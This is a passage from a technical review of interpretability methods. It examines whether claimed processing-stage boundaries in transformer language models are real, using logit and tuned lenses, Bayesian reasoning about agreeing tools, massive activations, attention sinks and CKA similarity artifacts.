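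The amount of flattening varies between models. In the same small model, removing the largest coordinate at the sink token changed the root-mean-square size of the vector by only about 5 percent, so that coordinate alone would barely flatten the prediction. In LLaMA2-7B, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few massive activations almost entirely determine the divisor at the tokens where they occur. Normalization then pushes the other coordinates close to zero and makes the vectors of different tokens extremely similar.

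Experiments on GPT-2 models confirm that extra length can flatten a prediction. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) increased the activity of a final-layer neuron that has little direct effect on the logits. This raised the LayerNorm divisor and, in most cases, the entropy of the output, while largely preserving the ranking of tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that such neurons write almost entirely to directions that the output matrix nearly cancels. The flattening is therefore part of how the model sets its confidence at the final layer, but it may not have this role at a middle layer, because later layers can remove the extra length before the model makes its prediction.

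### What a tuned lens changes

A tuned lens can prevent the flattening because its matrix A can shrink the outlier before normalization. The lenses that Belrose and colleagues trained for Pythia 12B seem to adapt to the outliers. A lens trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions did worse on layers without them than a lens trained on a layer without them did on layers with them. If a boundary appears under the logit lens but not under a tuned lens, possible causes include an outlier and a change of format, such as a rotation, that A can also undo.

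*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Under the logit lens, their predictions converged later for rare tokens than for very common ones, so the researchers trained tuned lenses to test whether the logit lens itself caused this gap.

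| Model | Gap under logit lens (share of depth) | Gap under tuned lens (share of depth) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.151 | 0.152 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.111 | 0.138 | 1.25 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.76 |

Rare tokens converged later under both lenses in every model, so the delay isn't just a product of the logit lens. Its size is less certain, because the ratios run from 0.73 to 1.25 and training the lenses on random tokens may have affected their calibration. The delay is also limited evidence about stage boundaries, because it is a difference between two depths and would be the same if the logit lens placed both five layers too late.

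*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also found little difference between the lenses in an exploratory check with one random seed and only some of the layers. But the choice of lens matters in some models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a lens-based score for geography facts at a late layer of a Qwen model was 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with a tuned lens. The tuned lens also made information appear at earlier layers, so a boundary placed where information first appears would move earlier too.

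In the same study, however, the logit lens was better than the tuned lens for choosing the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which adding a vector would best steer the output. The logit lens chose the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five task families, while the tuned lens did so for only one. A researcher who reports a lens boundary should therefore give its layer under both lenses, measured on the same text.

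## Weighing agreement when the tools may share a cause

Agreement among tools may still be evidence for a boundary even when one artifact could have affected all their results. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tools would be to agree if there were no boundary. Psychologists and philosophers of science studied this problem long before transformer interpretability research began.

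### Why agreement persuades

Agreement persuades because several tools are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting it. If each of m methods goes wrong with probability p₀, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them go wrong is

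p₀ᵐ

If four tools are each wrong one time in five and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong only about once in 600 cases. By this reasoning, agreement among several mediocre tools can be strong evidence.

Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly presume that their methods are independent. His example is a set of twelve mathematical models of group selection, the process by which natural selection favours some groups over others. Nearly all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But when the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles, he found that it could overwhelm selection on individuals in the opposite direction. Wade then identified five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them. Some of the modellers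 were sympathetic to group selection, so differences in the researchers' views had not made their methods independent.

The formula needs conditional independence. Two tools are conditionally independent if, among models that have a boundary at layer 16, one tool's report gives no information about the other's, and the same is true among models that have none. For the second group, this means

P(both report | no boundary) = P(first reports | no boundary) × P(second reports | no boundary)

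Across all models taken together, the tools' reports should be correlated, because if both tools can detect real boundaries, one is more likely to report a boundary when the other does. A shared artifact breaks the independence condition among models without a boundary by making both tools wrong at the same time.

### What four reports are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change a researcher's confidence. It is the probability of the result if there is a boundary, divided by its probability if there is none. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

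Suppose each tool reports a boundary at layer 16 with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.2 if there isn't. (The 0.2 is close to the 0.16 worked out earlier for a tool that places its boundary at random.) One report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and four conditionally independent reports have a ratio of 0.8⁴/0.2⁴, or 256.

Now suppose that an artifact causes most of the false reports. It is present in 20 percent of the models without a boundary, and where it is present, each tool reports a boundary with probability 0.9. That accounts for 0.18 of the false-report rate of 0.2. The other 0.02 comes from the models without the artifact, where each tool reports a boundary with probability 0.025. A researcher who tested the tools one at a time would notice no difference from the first case, because each still has rates of 0.8 and 0.2. But the probability that all four report a boundary that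 isn't there is now

0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.025⁴ ≈ 0.131

which is about 80 times what it was. The ratio for four reports falls to 0.4096/0.131, or about 3.1, so the four tools together are worth less than one of them alone.

If there is no boundary, the first report makes it 90 percent likely that the artifact is present, so the second tool has an 81 percent chance of also reporting a boundary. That chance would be 80 percent if the boundary were real, so the second tool's agreement is very slight evidence against the boundary.

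If the researcher already knows that the artifact is present, the reports are even weaker evidence. Suppose each tool then reports a boundary with probability 0.95 if there is one and 0.9 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio for four reports is (0.95/0.9)⁴, or about 1.24.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a boundary, starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 | 50 percent |
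| Four reports, conditionally independent | 256 | 98 percent |
| Four reports, artifact possible | 3.1 | 44 percent |
| Four reports, artifact known to be present | 1.24 | 24 percent |

The rates are illustrative, and the calculations assume that the artifact affects every tool equally and that nothing else links the tools' errors. The third row also omits the artifact when a boundary exists, which is unrealistic because a model could easily have both. Suppose the artifact is also present in 20 percent of the models with a boundary, that tools report a boundary with probability 0.95 when both are present, and that their overall rate across models with a boundary stays at 0.8. Four reports are then worth 3.3, so the conclusion still holds.

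In this version, one tool's report combined with a reliable check that finds no artifact is much better evidence than reports from four tools without a check. The ratio for a single tool's report is about 30 if the artifact is absent and 1.06 if it is present.

### How psychologists separate the trait from the method

Psychologists have a similar difficulty when two tests of a personality trait agree, because the tests may share a format as well as a subject. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the method. In one animal study they reanalysed, the apparatus affected the results more than the drive being measured did. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, while hunger measured by the wheel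 and hunger measured by an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48.

When two methods measure only one trait, a high correlation between them could come from the trait or from something the methods share. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several traits by several methods. Two methods should agree better when they measure the same trait than when they measure different ones.

A researcher could apply this to stage boundaries by using each tool to locate two boundaries in a set of models, such as the end of detokenization and the start of prediction ensembling in the four-stage hypothesis. Across the models, the lens's estimate of where prediction ensembling starts should track the similarity matrix's estimate of the same boundary more closely than it tracks the matrix's estimate of where detokenization ends. If it doesn't, the tools may agree because of something they share,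 and their agreement is poor evidence for that particular boundary.

Campbell and Fiske also point out that independence is a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical measurements shows only that the measurement is repeatable, while agreement between two methods with as little as possible in common is evidence that they measure something real. A logit lens and a tuned lens are so similar that their agreement mostly shows repeatability. A lens and a matrix entropy curve have less in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence, though both start from the same residual vectors.

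Whether a shared cause is a confound also depends on what the researcher is studying. A sudden massive activation is a confound for someone looking for a new stage of processing, but it is part of the subject for someone studying attention sinks.

### When a different instrument adds less than a repeated one

One might expect a report from a new instrument always to be worth more than a second report from the old one. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it isn't. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability r, or it is a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. For two positive reports about the same thing, two independent instruments give more support than one instrument used twice only if

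2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

If r and a are both 0.5, the condition holds. In the simplest case, where the instruments test the hypothesis directly, the likelihood ratio is 9 when two positive reports come from different instruments and 5 when they come from the same one. If r is 0.3 and a is 0.2, two reports from the same instrument are stronger evidence, with a ratio of 11.7 compared with 9.9 for different instruments. A randomizer that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so a second positive report from the same instrument is good evidence that the instrument works.

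A randomizer that nearly always gives positive reports has the opposite effect. Suppose that r is 0.2 and a is 0.9, and that one instrument tests two different predictions, each with a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The first positive report has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, but the two together have a ratio of only 1.02, because the second mostly suggests that the instrument would have given positive reports anyway. Rules that find a boundary in any curve are suspect for the same reason.

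The model fits outliers less well, because an outlier biases a tool in the same direction every time rather than making it err at random, so running the tool again repeats the error. Claveau (2013) found in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that varied sources regain their advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased, although difficulties return when independence is a matter of degree. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows for both bias and random error, and finds that repetition still sometimes beats variety, but in a considerably smaller range of cases.

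It is still unsafe to judge independence by how different two methods look. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods whose results are probabilistically independent. They argue that the first doesn't guarantee the second, and that combined results from methods that differ in the first way can confirm a hypothesis less than one result alone. The four tools that were worth 4 singly but 3.1 together are an example. A lens and a CKA matrix have little mathematics in common, but a single outlier coordinate that varies between tokens can change both.

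### The bacterial mesosome

Biologists spent years studying a structure that their own methods had probably created. In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see folded pouches of membrane, later named mesosomes, inside certain bacteria. Some biologists thought they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, and in an influential model, they separated the two copies of a dividing cell's DNA.

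Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls how doubts about mesosomes arose. Around 1967 Nanninga began to study the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracturing, in which the microscopist freezes a cell, breaks it open in a vacuum and makes a metal replica of the broken surface. The method needs no chemical fixation, the treatment that normally preserved cells for the microscope. Cells frozen without fixation had no visible mesosomes. When Nanninga fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing and fracturing them, mesosomes appeared. The imaging method was the same, so the difference pointed to fixation as the cause. Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility.

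Philosophers still disagree about the lesson. In 1993 Nicolas Rasmussen used the case to argue against robustness as a test of what is real. According to Culp's summary of his argument in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists spent 15 years preparing specimens by various techniques and interpreting the results as support for mesosomes before concluding that the structures were artifacts. Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research shows the opposite, because the more robust body of data ultimately went against the mesosome. Hudson, in *Mesosomes* (1999), tested Culp's principles against the same episode and concluded that the microbiologists had instead relied on what he calls "reliable process reasoning", in which they asked whether each experimental process was reliable and justified their answers.

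Part of the disagreement is about what makes evidence varied. Fifteen years of micrographs look impressive if we count every technique used, but weaker if we count only those that would have shown no mesosomes had fixation created them. Nanninga ran such a test by examining unfixed cells.

*Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (Afonso, Botting and colleagues, 2026) reports inward membrane folds that resemble mesosomes in whole cells frozen without chemical fixation. The species is only distantly related to *B. subtilis*, so the result doesn't restore the original micrographs as evidence. Still, showing how an artifact could produce an appearance doesn't prove that nothing real ever looks like that. Likewise, if a boundary disappears when a researcher removes an outlier, the original evidence for it has failed, but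 the model may still have a boundary there.

### Rival explanations and the value of a further tool

Tools used on the same model nearly always share something, so researchers could hardly ever use agreement as evidence if it counted only when the tools were fully independent. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that full independence is the wrong requirement. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, which Robert Brown investigated in 1827. Brown first saw it in the pollen of one plant, then in pollen from other plants, and finally in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx.

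These experiments were far from independent. Most of them used the same liquid and the same kind of apparatus, and a fault in either could have misled Brown every time. They were still valuable because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Testing pollen from other plants ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause, and testing minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. On Schupbach's account, a new method is usefully different if we would expect its result to agree with the earlier ones under the favoured hypothesis and to disagree under a remaining rival. The gain from eliminating a rival depends on how plausible it was and how well it had explained the results so far.

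In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the limits of this account when the agreeing methods are theoretical models. Tools that measure a trained network are more like Brown's experiments, because they all measure the same object under different conditions.

The earlier example shows how much the choice of tool can matter. After four reports with a possible artifact, the probability of a boundary was 44 percent, and nearly all the rest belonged to the artifact. The value of a fifth tool's agreement is

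P(fifth tool agrees | boundary, first four reports) / P(fifth tool agrees | no boundary, first four reports)

If the fifth tool is like the others, this ratio is about 0.8/0.9, and its agreement lowers the probability of a boundary to 41 percent. If instead the artifact doesn't affect the fifth tool, and the tool reports a false boundary with probability only 0.025, the ratio is about 32. Agreement then raises the probability of a boundary to 96 percent, while disagreement lowers it to 14 percent.

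Another tool strengthens the evidence for a boundary to the extent that it would have disagreed with the others if the artifact alone explained their agreement. The tool must also be able to detect a boundary, since one that almost never reports anything would disagree whether or not a boundary existed. Its agreement helps only against the alternative explanations the researcher has considered. A second artifact that affects all five tools would leave their agreement as doubtful as before.

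A tool can therefore be valuable against one artifact and useless against another, depending on its invariances. When matrix entropy shows a boundary, the logit lens averaged over tokens is a better check than CKA if the suspected artifact is a single token with huge activations, but CKA is better if the suspect is a huge coordinate with the same value at every token.

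## Checking for massive activations

Researchers should check for massive activations before any other artifact. Most decoder-only models have them on at least one token of every prompt, and a researcher can work out much of their effect on matrix entropy from vector lengths alone.

### How they arise and end

Sun and colleagues plotted the three largest values in the residual stream after every block, next to the largest values that each block added. The stream's largest values rise sharply in the early blocks, stay almost level for most of the model, and fall abruptly near the end. The rise comes from one or two early feed-forward blocks, which add extreme values at a few tokens. The middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, so the extreme values stay nearly unchanged. One or a few late blocks then cancel them by adding values of about the same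 size with the opposite sign.

The long plateau depends on the residual connections. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), networks without these connections still developed massive activations in early layers, but the activations mostly did not reach later layers.

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward half of layer 2 (block 4 of 64) adds the extreme values, and the feed-forward half of layer 31 (block 62) cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward half of layer 7 (block 14 of 72) adds them, and the feed-forward halves of layers 35 and 36 (blocks 70 and 72) cancel them. The table converts the results for six models to layers.

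| Model | Number of layers | Layers that add the extreme values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45, 46, 47, 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

This life cycle alone gives a model an early boundary and a late one. A tool that responds to one token's massive activations will divide Qwen3 8B into a short early stage, a long middle stage that begins at layer 7, and a final stage of one or two layers, even if every other token's vector changes smoothly throughout.

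Within a model family, the onset also stays at nearly the same layer number as models get deeper. It is layer 7 in both Qwen3 models and layer 4 or 5 in both Qwen2.5 models. The outer phases in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* behave similarly. Massive activations could produce that pattern, but the resemblance doesn't show that they did.

Massive activations don't begin or end near mid-depth in any of the six models. In Llama 2 7B, they appear suddenly at layer 2, which can't explain a claimed boundary at layer 16.

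### Why the onset is abrupt

The feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models multiply two projections of their input together. If the input points in a direction that makes both projections large, the output grows with the square of the input's component in that direction. Sun and colleagues approximate the output in an affected coordinate as

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the normalized input, s is a trigger direction that all the affected coordinates nearly share, and λ is a large constant. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. A modest change in the input can therefore cause a jump in the stream, so the jump is weak evidence that the model has started a new kind of processing.

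The approximation assumes that SiLU, the function the block applies to one of the two projections, leaves its input almost unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined six models and found that this assumption approximately holds in only one. They traced the onset of massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's input. In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four tokens.

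To test whether coordinate 894 was the trigger, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into that coordinate, but not when they moved it into either of two others. The two accounts disagree about what triggers the block, but in both the output grows with the square of the trigger.

The first token almost always triggers massive activations. This token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Sun and colleagues placed vocabulary items in the first position in seven models, and in each model more than 98 percent of the items developed massive activations. The same items rarely did so in later positions. In a prompt without a BOS token, the first word will therefore usually carry the massive activations. Periods and newlines sometimes carry them too, because these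 tokens attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

### What one long vector does to anisotropy and entropy

The proof by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that one long enough vector forces matrix entropy down is short. Let X be the matrix with one token's vector per row, and let x₀ be the row for the huge token. Define

M = ‖x₀‖²

R = Σ ‖xᵢ‖², summed over all the other tokens

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀

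M is the huge token's squared length, R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and α is the fraction of R that lies along the huge token's direction.

The square of the largest singular value, σ₁², is the greatest amount of squared length that any one direction accounts for. It must be at least the amount that lies along x₀. The huge token contributes M to that amount, and each other token contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, so

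σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The total squared length is M + R. Dividing by it gives a lower bound, p, on the share of the top direction, which is one of the two measures of anisotropy:

share of top direction ≥ p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

For a given top share, entropy is highest when the remaining squared length is spread evenly over all the other directions. If there are r directions in total, and p is at least 1/r, this gives

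entropy ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

Suppose a text has 512 tokens. One token's vector has length 100, and the other 511 have length 1 and are perpendicular to it, so α is 0. Then M is 10,000 and R is 511, so p is 10,000/10,511, or 0.951. The top direction therefore holds at least 95 percent of the squared length.

The three terms of the entropy bound are 0.047, 0.147 and 0.303, which add up to 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The highest possible entropy with 512 directions is log 512, or 6.24 nats. If all the vectors are perpendicular, lengthening one of them from 1 to 100 lowers the entropy from 6.24 to 0.50 nats, even though no ordinary token has changed.

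| Length of the one long vector | Share of top direction, at least | Entropy in nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 percent | 6.24 |
| 10 | 16 percent | 5.66 |
| 30 | 64 percent | 2.91 |
| 100 | 95 percent | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 percent | 0.01 |

The effect also depends on the number of tokens in the text. With 4,096 tokens instead of 512, a vector of length 100 guarantees a top share of only 71 percent, and the entropy could be as high as 3.02 nats out of a maximum of 8.32. Entropy curves from short and long prompts may therefore differ even if the model treats every token the same way.

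The theorem singles out one token, but a prompt may contain several with huge activation vectors. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, these vectors point in almost the same direction after the onset. Nearly all of their squared length then counts toward αR, so the bound is still useful.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the bound with the measured entropy at each layer of Pythia 410M. The bound was loose in the early layers and nearly exact in the middle ones, where the BOS vector dominated. The BOS token therefore accounts for almost all of the low entropy in the model's middle layers.

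### Correlations across layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also checked whether the changes occur at the same layers in practice. They measured the BOS norm, matrix entropy and sink rate at every layer of six models, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. The sink rate is the fraction of a layer's attention heads that give the BOS token at least 30 percent of their attention on average.

They then correlated the changes from one layer to the next. Across models, changes in BOS norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy at the same layer (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.58 with changes in sink rate one layer later (standard deviation 0.25).

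Llama 3 8B was an extreme outlier. Its BOS vector is already very long in almost every layer, so its length hardly changes from layer to layer and there is little to correlate. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, this lowers the average correlation and widens the spread. In the other models, each correlation is still computed from at most a few dozen layer-to-layer changes. One or two of these are much larger than the rest, so the result depends mostly on whether both quantities jump at the same layer.

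The theorem implies that entropy is low when one token's activation norm is large enough, so the correlation of −0.9 mainly confirms that real models meet that condition. The weaker correlation with sink rate is more informative, because the theorem doesn't cover attention.

Gemma 7B reaches the same condition in a different way. All its token vectors start very long, probably because of the embedding layer. The BOS vector stays long while the others shrink, and the others grow again in the late layers. The entropy falls because R falls, with no jump in M, so a researcher who looked only for a sudden rise in the largest values would miss it.

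### Why changing the prompts doesn't remove the boundary

The layer where massive activations appear hardly depends on the prompt. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B several kinds of prompts, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000, and massive activations first appeared at layer 7 every time. A boundary caused by massive activations will therefore stay in place when the researcher changes the prompts.

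Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) found no massive activations in Pythia models at the start of training (*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*). A boundary caused by massive activations should therefore disappear in an untrained network, as a real one would.

Partly trained checkpoints are more useful here. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in Pythia 410M and 6.9B, the long BOS vector, the low entropy and the attention sinks all emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000. To pass the test, a boundary would have to appear well before that step.

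### Attention sinks and the Mix-Compress-Refine proposal

Massive activations also coincide with a real change in how the model works. After normalization, a token with massive activations has almost the same vector in every prompt, which gives attention heads something consistent to attend to. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found attention sinks in the layers after layer 7, where the massive activations begin. The delay makes sense because attention comes before the feed-forward block within a layer, so heads can respond to the new values only from the next layer onward.

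A head that attends mostly to the BOS token adds little to the stream, because the vectors it reads from that token are close to zero. Sinks therefore reduce the exchange of information between the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the entropy of the attention weights to measure how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens. Their score fell from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers.

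It is less clear whether sinks depend on massive activations or the other way around. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as a means of creating sinks, but not a necessary one, since changing the training setup can remove the massive activations and keep the sinks. McClendon and colleagues build on an explanation in which sinks lead to massive activations during training. When many later tokens attend to one token, their training signals accumulate there, which may make its activations grow.

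Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine these results in a proposal called Mix-Compress-Refine. In at most the first 20 percent of layers, attention is broad and tokens exchange information. From there to about 85 percent of the depth, the BOS vector dominates, entropy is low and attention sinks limit the exchange. In the remaining layers, token norms become more equal and heads attend sharply to particular positions, such as the previous token.

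The evidence for the middle phase is uneven. One long vector is enough to cause the drop in entropy, so the drop doesn't show that the model compresses its representations of ordinary tokens. The attention measurements are better evidence because they relate directly to what the layers do. Linear probe accuracy peaks between 25 and 75 percent of the depth, which fits the proposal but doesn't place either boundary precisely.

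The logit lens results fit the proposed boundaries less well. In sufficiently large models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions is mostly flat until 40 to 60 percent of the depth and then rises sharply, in the middle of the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't count this rise as a new phase, because massive activations neither appear nor disappear there. So they define their phases partly by massive activations, and the lens boundary near mid-depth needs another explanation.

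### Where the usual pattern fails

Published onset layers are not always reliable. Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations arise in a single layer, which is between layers 2 and 7 in all ten models they list. They give layer 7 for Qwen3 8B, as do Sun and colleagues. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS vector grows in more than one step in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B.

Results for the Llama 3 family differ more. Shi and colleagues put the onset at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced it to the first layer in Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of layers. The models aren't identical and the criteria for an onset differ, so a researcher should locate the onset in the model under study, with the prompts used for the claim.

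Shi and colleagues also report, but don't explain, that Qwen3-4B produces massive activations again in its last two layers. These may be the values that cancel the earlier ones, since the cancelling blocks in Qwen3 8B are also in the last two layers. A plot of vector length doesn't show whether a block's output has the opposite sign.

Hybrid models depart much further from the pattern. Models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear alternate full attention layers with linear attention layers. In a full attention layer, each token can draw on every earlier token directly. A linear attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, which uses fewer computing resources on long texts.

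In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in these models peak in the layer immediately before each full attention layer and then fall. They tested five types of linear attention in models with 1.3 billion parameters and one full attention layer in every 12. For every type, the peak came in that layer in at least 99.9 percent of cases.

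When full attention layers are closer together, the values stay high between the peaks. In the Gated DeltaNet design, the values between two peaks averaged 18 percent of the lower peak when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78 percent when one in three did. Su and colleagues found the same kinds of peaks and plateaus in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

A hybrid model can therefore have apparent boundaries at regular intervals, including near mid-depth. In Qwen3.5, every fourth layer uses full attention, so any claimed boundary would be within two layers of a possible peak and would count as a match under a two-layer tolerance.

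### A detection procedure

The check should use the same prompts and tokens that were used to find the claimed boundary, before the researcher removes or rescales any activations. It helps to save the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward block, along with what each block added to it, because one measurement per layer isn't enough to tell which block caused a jump in activation size.

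Artificial prompts need extra care. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) found that a prompt made of one repeated token increased the LayerNorm divisor in Phi-2 by a factor of 8 to 15, while repeating a four-token sequence left it roughly normal. When a single token is repeated, long vectors may therefore occur throughout the prompt, not just at its start.

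The researcher then makes two plots against depth, both with logarithmic vertical axes. One shows the three largest absolute values in the stream and the median absolute value. The other shows the norm of the first token's vector and the median norm of the other tokens' vectors. The second plot would reveal a case like Gemma 7B, where the ordinary tokens change and the first one doesn't.

By a common rule of thumb, a value is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that this rule fails in small models. In Pythia-14M, the largest value is below 100 and only 83 times the median, yet it shows the same sharp rise. In Pythia-12B, the ratio is about 3,200. The huge token's share of the total squared length, M/(M + R), is more useful for stage claims because it gives a lower bound on the top direction's share at any model size.

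Next, the researcher lists the affected tokens and coordinates at each layer, perhaps starting with every token whose norm is more than ten times the median. Massive activations produce a short list that is much the same for every prompt. In Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues found them in coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062. A coordinate that is large at most tokens is a rogue dimension, which calls for a different check.

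The plots should follow the same token through all the layers. In hybrid models, the token with the largest value often changes from layer to layer, so a curve of the largest values may combine values from several tokens. Su and colleagues avoid this by tracking only the token that receives the most attention from later tokens, averaged over all full attention layers.

Finally, the researcher should compare the layers where the massive activations begin and end with the claimed boundary, using a tolerance chosen in advance. If matrix entropy is one of the tools, the researcher should also calculate the entropy bound at every layer and plot it with the measured curve. If the two curves nearly coincide on the low-entropy side of the boundary, the token with massive activations is enough to explain the low entropy there. If the measured entropy is far below the bound, something else must be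 lowering it.

Suppose CKA and matrix entropy both place a boundary at layer 7 of Qwen3 8B. Massive activations appear at this layer and affect both tools, so their agreement is weak evidence that the other tokens change there. Repeating both measurements without the token with massive activations would test whether the other tokens change. If a standardized probe also changes at layer 7, that token is ruled out as the direct cause of the probe's change, but the start of attention sinks could still be the cause.

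Massive activations can gradually bend an entropy curve even when the claimed boundary is far from where they start and end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the average norm of the other tokens starts to rise at 40 to 60 percent of the depth, long before the last phase. In the example with 512 perpendicular vectors, suppose the long vector keeps its length of 100 while the others grow from 1 to 5. The top direction's share falls from 95 to 44 percent, and the entropy rises from 0.50 to 4.18 nats. A breakpoint fitted to that rise could easily land in the middle of the model, although the massive activations have not changed.

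## Checking whether a few inputs create the blocks in a similarity matrix

A few inputs can create a bright square in a CKA heatmap if they stay the same from layer to layer and their vectors are much longer than the rest. The square is therefore not enough to show that those layers represent all the inputs in nearly the same way. In language models, massive activations at the BOS token are a reason to suspect that a few inputs are responsible. The clearest precedent comes from image networks, where the researchers who discovered the blocks later identified the images that caused them.

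### Blocks in large image networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets (image classifiers with residual connections), mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In the deepest and widest networks, the CKA heatmap had a large bright square, usually in the later layers. Smaller networks trained on less data had one too, so the square depended on the network's size relative to its training set. Wide networks without residual connections also had the squares, so the terms that layers share through the running sum of residual connections can't be the whole explanation.

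Every training run of a large network produced a block, though its size and position varied. When Nguyen and colleagues compared two runs, the layers inside one run's block were highly dissimilar to those inside the other's. Layers outside the blocks were more alike across runs. If the block were a stage of processing that large networks need, we would expect its layers to be more similar across runs.

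### CKA in principal components

Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA can be written in terms of each layer's principal components:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Here uᵢ is the i-th principal component of the first layer, written as a list with one entry per input and scaled to length 1. The variance it explains is λᵢ. The components vⱼ and variances μⱼ are defined the same way for the second layer.

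If λ₁ and μ₁ are far larger than the other variances, only one term in each sum matters. The numerator is then about λ₁μ₁(u₁ · v₁)² and the denominator about λ₁μ₁, so

CKA ≈ (u₁ · v₁)²

This is the squared cosine between the two first components. All the other components have dropped out.

The first component can dominate CKA even when its share of the variance is well below 100%, because the formula multiplies variances. Suppose two layers have the same first component, which explains a share s of the variance in each. The rest is spread evenly over 100 other components that are unrelated between the layers. Then CKA = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²/100).

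| Share of variance in the first component | CKA between the layers |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.55 |
| 20 percent | 0.86 |
| 50 percent | 0.99 |
| 90 percent | 0.9999 |

With half of the variance unrelated, the heatmap would still show the two layers as nearly identical.

A single input can supply the shared component. If one input's vector is far from all the others, u₁ has an entry close to 1 for that input and entries close to 0 for the rest. Any two layers where the same input is far from the others have almost the same first component, however they represent the other inputs.

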